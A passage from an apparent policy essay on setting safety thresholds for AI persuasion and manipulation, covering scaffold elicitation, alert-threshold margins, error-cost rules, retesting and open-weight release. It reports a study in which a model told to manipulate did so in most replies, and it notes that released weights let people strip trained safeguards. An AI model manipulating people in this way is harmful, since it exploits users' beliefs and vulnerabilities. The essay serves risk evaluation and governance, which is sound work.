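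The results also depended on the country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their existing view but more likely to act. A developer that tests only in Britain or the US could therefore misjudge the effect elsewhere.

The study tests one model, Gemini 3 Pro, with two prompts, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, or how persuasive the model would be with the best prompt. The researchers could use harsher prompts on simulated participants than they could ethically use on real people. The same ethical limit applies to every test of manipulation on human volunteers, so these tests, which measure harm most directly, will usually leave out the most harmful scaffolds. The researchers also didn't test the model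 as a tool for producing campaign material or give it detailed knowledge of vulnerable individuals.

### How large a safety margin

A developer that can't test the most dangerous scaffolds needs a margin below its main threshold. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main thresholds so that it has warning when a model may reach a main threshold before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google studies how close the model is to the main threshold and prepares a response. It can also raise the alert threshold if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the main threshold.

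The alert threshold should leave room for better scaffolds as well as better models:

alert threshold = limit − expected gain from better scaffolds − allowance for measurement error

The British experiments give rough values for the invented 10-point limit. The best prompt added about 2.3 points, and reply selection added about 0.6 for commercial models and 2.3 for open ones. With an allowance of one point for error, these are the alert thresholds:

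| Models | Tested with the basic prompt | Tested with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Open | 4.4 | 6.7 |

Under the formula, a developer that has already tried the best prompt needs a smaller margin, which gives developers a reason to test thoroughly. A score of 8.34 with the basic prompt is too high to clear a model, since it is above both figures in the first column. The calculation adds the gains together, although they are not quite additive. It also covers only techniques that researchers already know about, so it does not account for a new design that works much better.

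### The cost of each error

If the margin is too small, a dangerous model can be wrongly judged to fall below the thresholds. Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of the thresholds as an acceptable risk for release, so a model tested with a poor scaffold could be released without the extra safeguards it needs. If someone else then finds a better scaffold, the developer may learn of it only after it has been used for fraud or an influence campaign.

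If the margin is too large, the developer spends money on unnecessary safeguards and may delay or weaken a useful product. The ability to change minds has good uses, such as correcting false beliefs about medicine. Google doesn't recommend stricter security for models that reach its manipulation threshold. It says that stricter security would hinder innovation, that the harm would develop relatively slowly, and that society could defend itself.

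The choice between the two errors can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that someone will build a system over the limit, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Extra safeguards are worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a dangerous capability passes 10%. If the developer can withdraw the model quickly, a miss might be only three times as bad, and the threshold rises to 25%. These ratios are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate for manipulation. But two evaluators who agree on every score can still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how bad each error is.

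A third kind of error is to put safeguards in the wrong place. For example, restrictions on a large commercial model would not stop anyone from using a small open model that a reward model has made just as persuasive.

### Thresholds on models or on deployed systems

The case for testing models with generous elicitation is that people who plan to misuse a model won't submit their systems for testing, so the developer is the last party that can examine the model before those people get it. A prompt or a memory module costs very little compared with training a model, so it is safest to assume that a determined user will have a good one.

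Taken to the extreme, this approach stops distinguishing between models, because almost any model can be part of a dangerous system if the solver is strong enough, as GRAIL's wins with a small model suggest. One remedy is to also run the scaffold on a model that anyone can already download and compare the results. If that model shifts opinions by 10.2 points and the new one by 10.6, restricting the new one prevents very little.

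Google uses a version of this comparison by considering what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. This approach is weak because every developer can point to the least careful competitor. Google says some safeguards will benefit society only if the whole industry adopts them.

Supporters of thresholds on deployed systems can argue that harm comes from products in use, and that refusals, monitoring and usage limits all change the risk. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro accepted nearly every such request without a jailbreak. Two equally persuasive models could therefore pose very different risks as products. The DeepMind study also supports testing in context, because its results for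 one subject didn't predict those for another.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A persuasive model that nobody uses in this way doesn't break that rule.

A product's safeguards protect only against people who use the product as sold. A test of the product won't measure what the model can do for a customer with direct access to it, a thief who has the weights, or a company that later adds a planner. Whoever builds a new system around the model may also lack the money or skill to test it properly.

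A developer deciding whether to release weights or let customers write their own prompts needs to elicit the model's capabilities generously, because it can't inspect every system in advance. Once a company runs a finished product, a threshold for that product is also useful. It can catch problems caused by the product's own memory, tools or instructions, and it makes the company that added them responsible for testing them.

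### Retesting when scaffolds improve

A better scaffold can make a score out of date even if the model never changes. Under Google's formal rule, the company decides whether to run a new full assessment after it trains a new version of a model, by checking whether that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine its earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable. A better scaffold from an outside group doesn't trigger a full assessment by itself, although Google also monitors models after release and may test more often if progress is fast.

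The Code is more flexible because it lets signatories choose their own trigger points for lighter tests. Its suggested triggers include the passage of time, the computing power available when the model runs, and the model's "affordances", such as access to tools. A developer could easily count a major new scaffold as a trigger.

Retesting on people is expensive, and no developer will do it at the necessary scale for every new scaffold. In the DeepMind study, the two prompts differed by about 3.4 percentage points in the share of people whose position on a policy they reversed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, researchers would need about 3,400 people per prompt who start out on the opposing side, which means recruiting nearly 8,000 per prompt.

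Simulated participants are cheaper than real people but less accurate. When the DeepMind researchers used them, the model told to manipulate did so in 64.5% of its replies, more than twice the rate with real people. Some of the increase may come from harsher prompts. The simulation still ranked the prompts in the same order as the tests with real people, so it could be good enough to choose which scaffolds to test on people.

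An evaluator could run this quick check whenever a new scaffold raises a comparable model's score by more than the evaluated model's remaining margin. A model at 8.34 has 1.66 points left before the 10-point limit, so a prompt that adds 2.3 points to a similar model's score would justify the check. The evaluator would still have to test the model itself, since the gain may not carry over.

### Models that nobody can recall

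A developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a bad retest by changing the safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. Once it has published the weights, it cannot do any of this for copies people have already downloaded. Google notes that releasing weights may also let people remove the safeguards trained into a model. Its framework still allows an open release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

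Evaluators should therefore judge an open-weight model by its score without refusals, with the best scaffold found and after some further training for the task. The margin should also be wider, because it has to cover every improvement in scaffolds for as long as people use the model. A miss does more harm when nobody can reverse it. If it does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the simple rule above justifies withholding the weights at a 5% chance that the system is dangerous.

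A developer can reduce the risk by releasing in stages. It could first offer the model through its own servers for several months, let outside researchers try to improve the scaffold, and publish the weights only if the best score levels off well below the limit. Users who need to run the model on their own machines would have to wait. Retesting is still worthwhile after the weights are public. Although the model can't be recalled, testers can use the results to warn banks, social media companies and election officials about what it can now do, and developers can use them to help decide on the next release.
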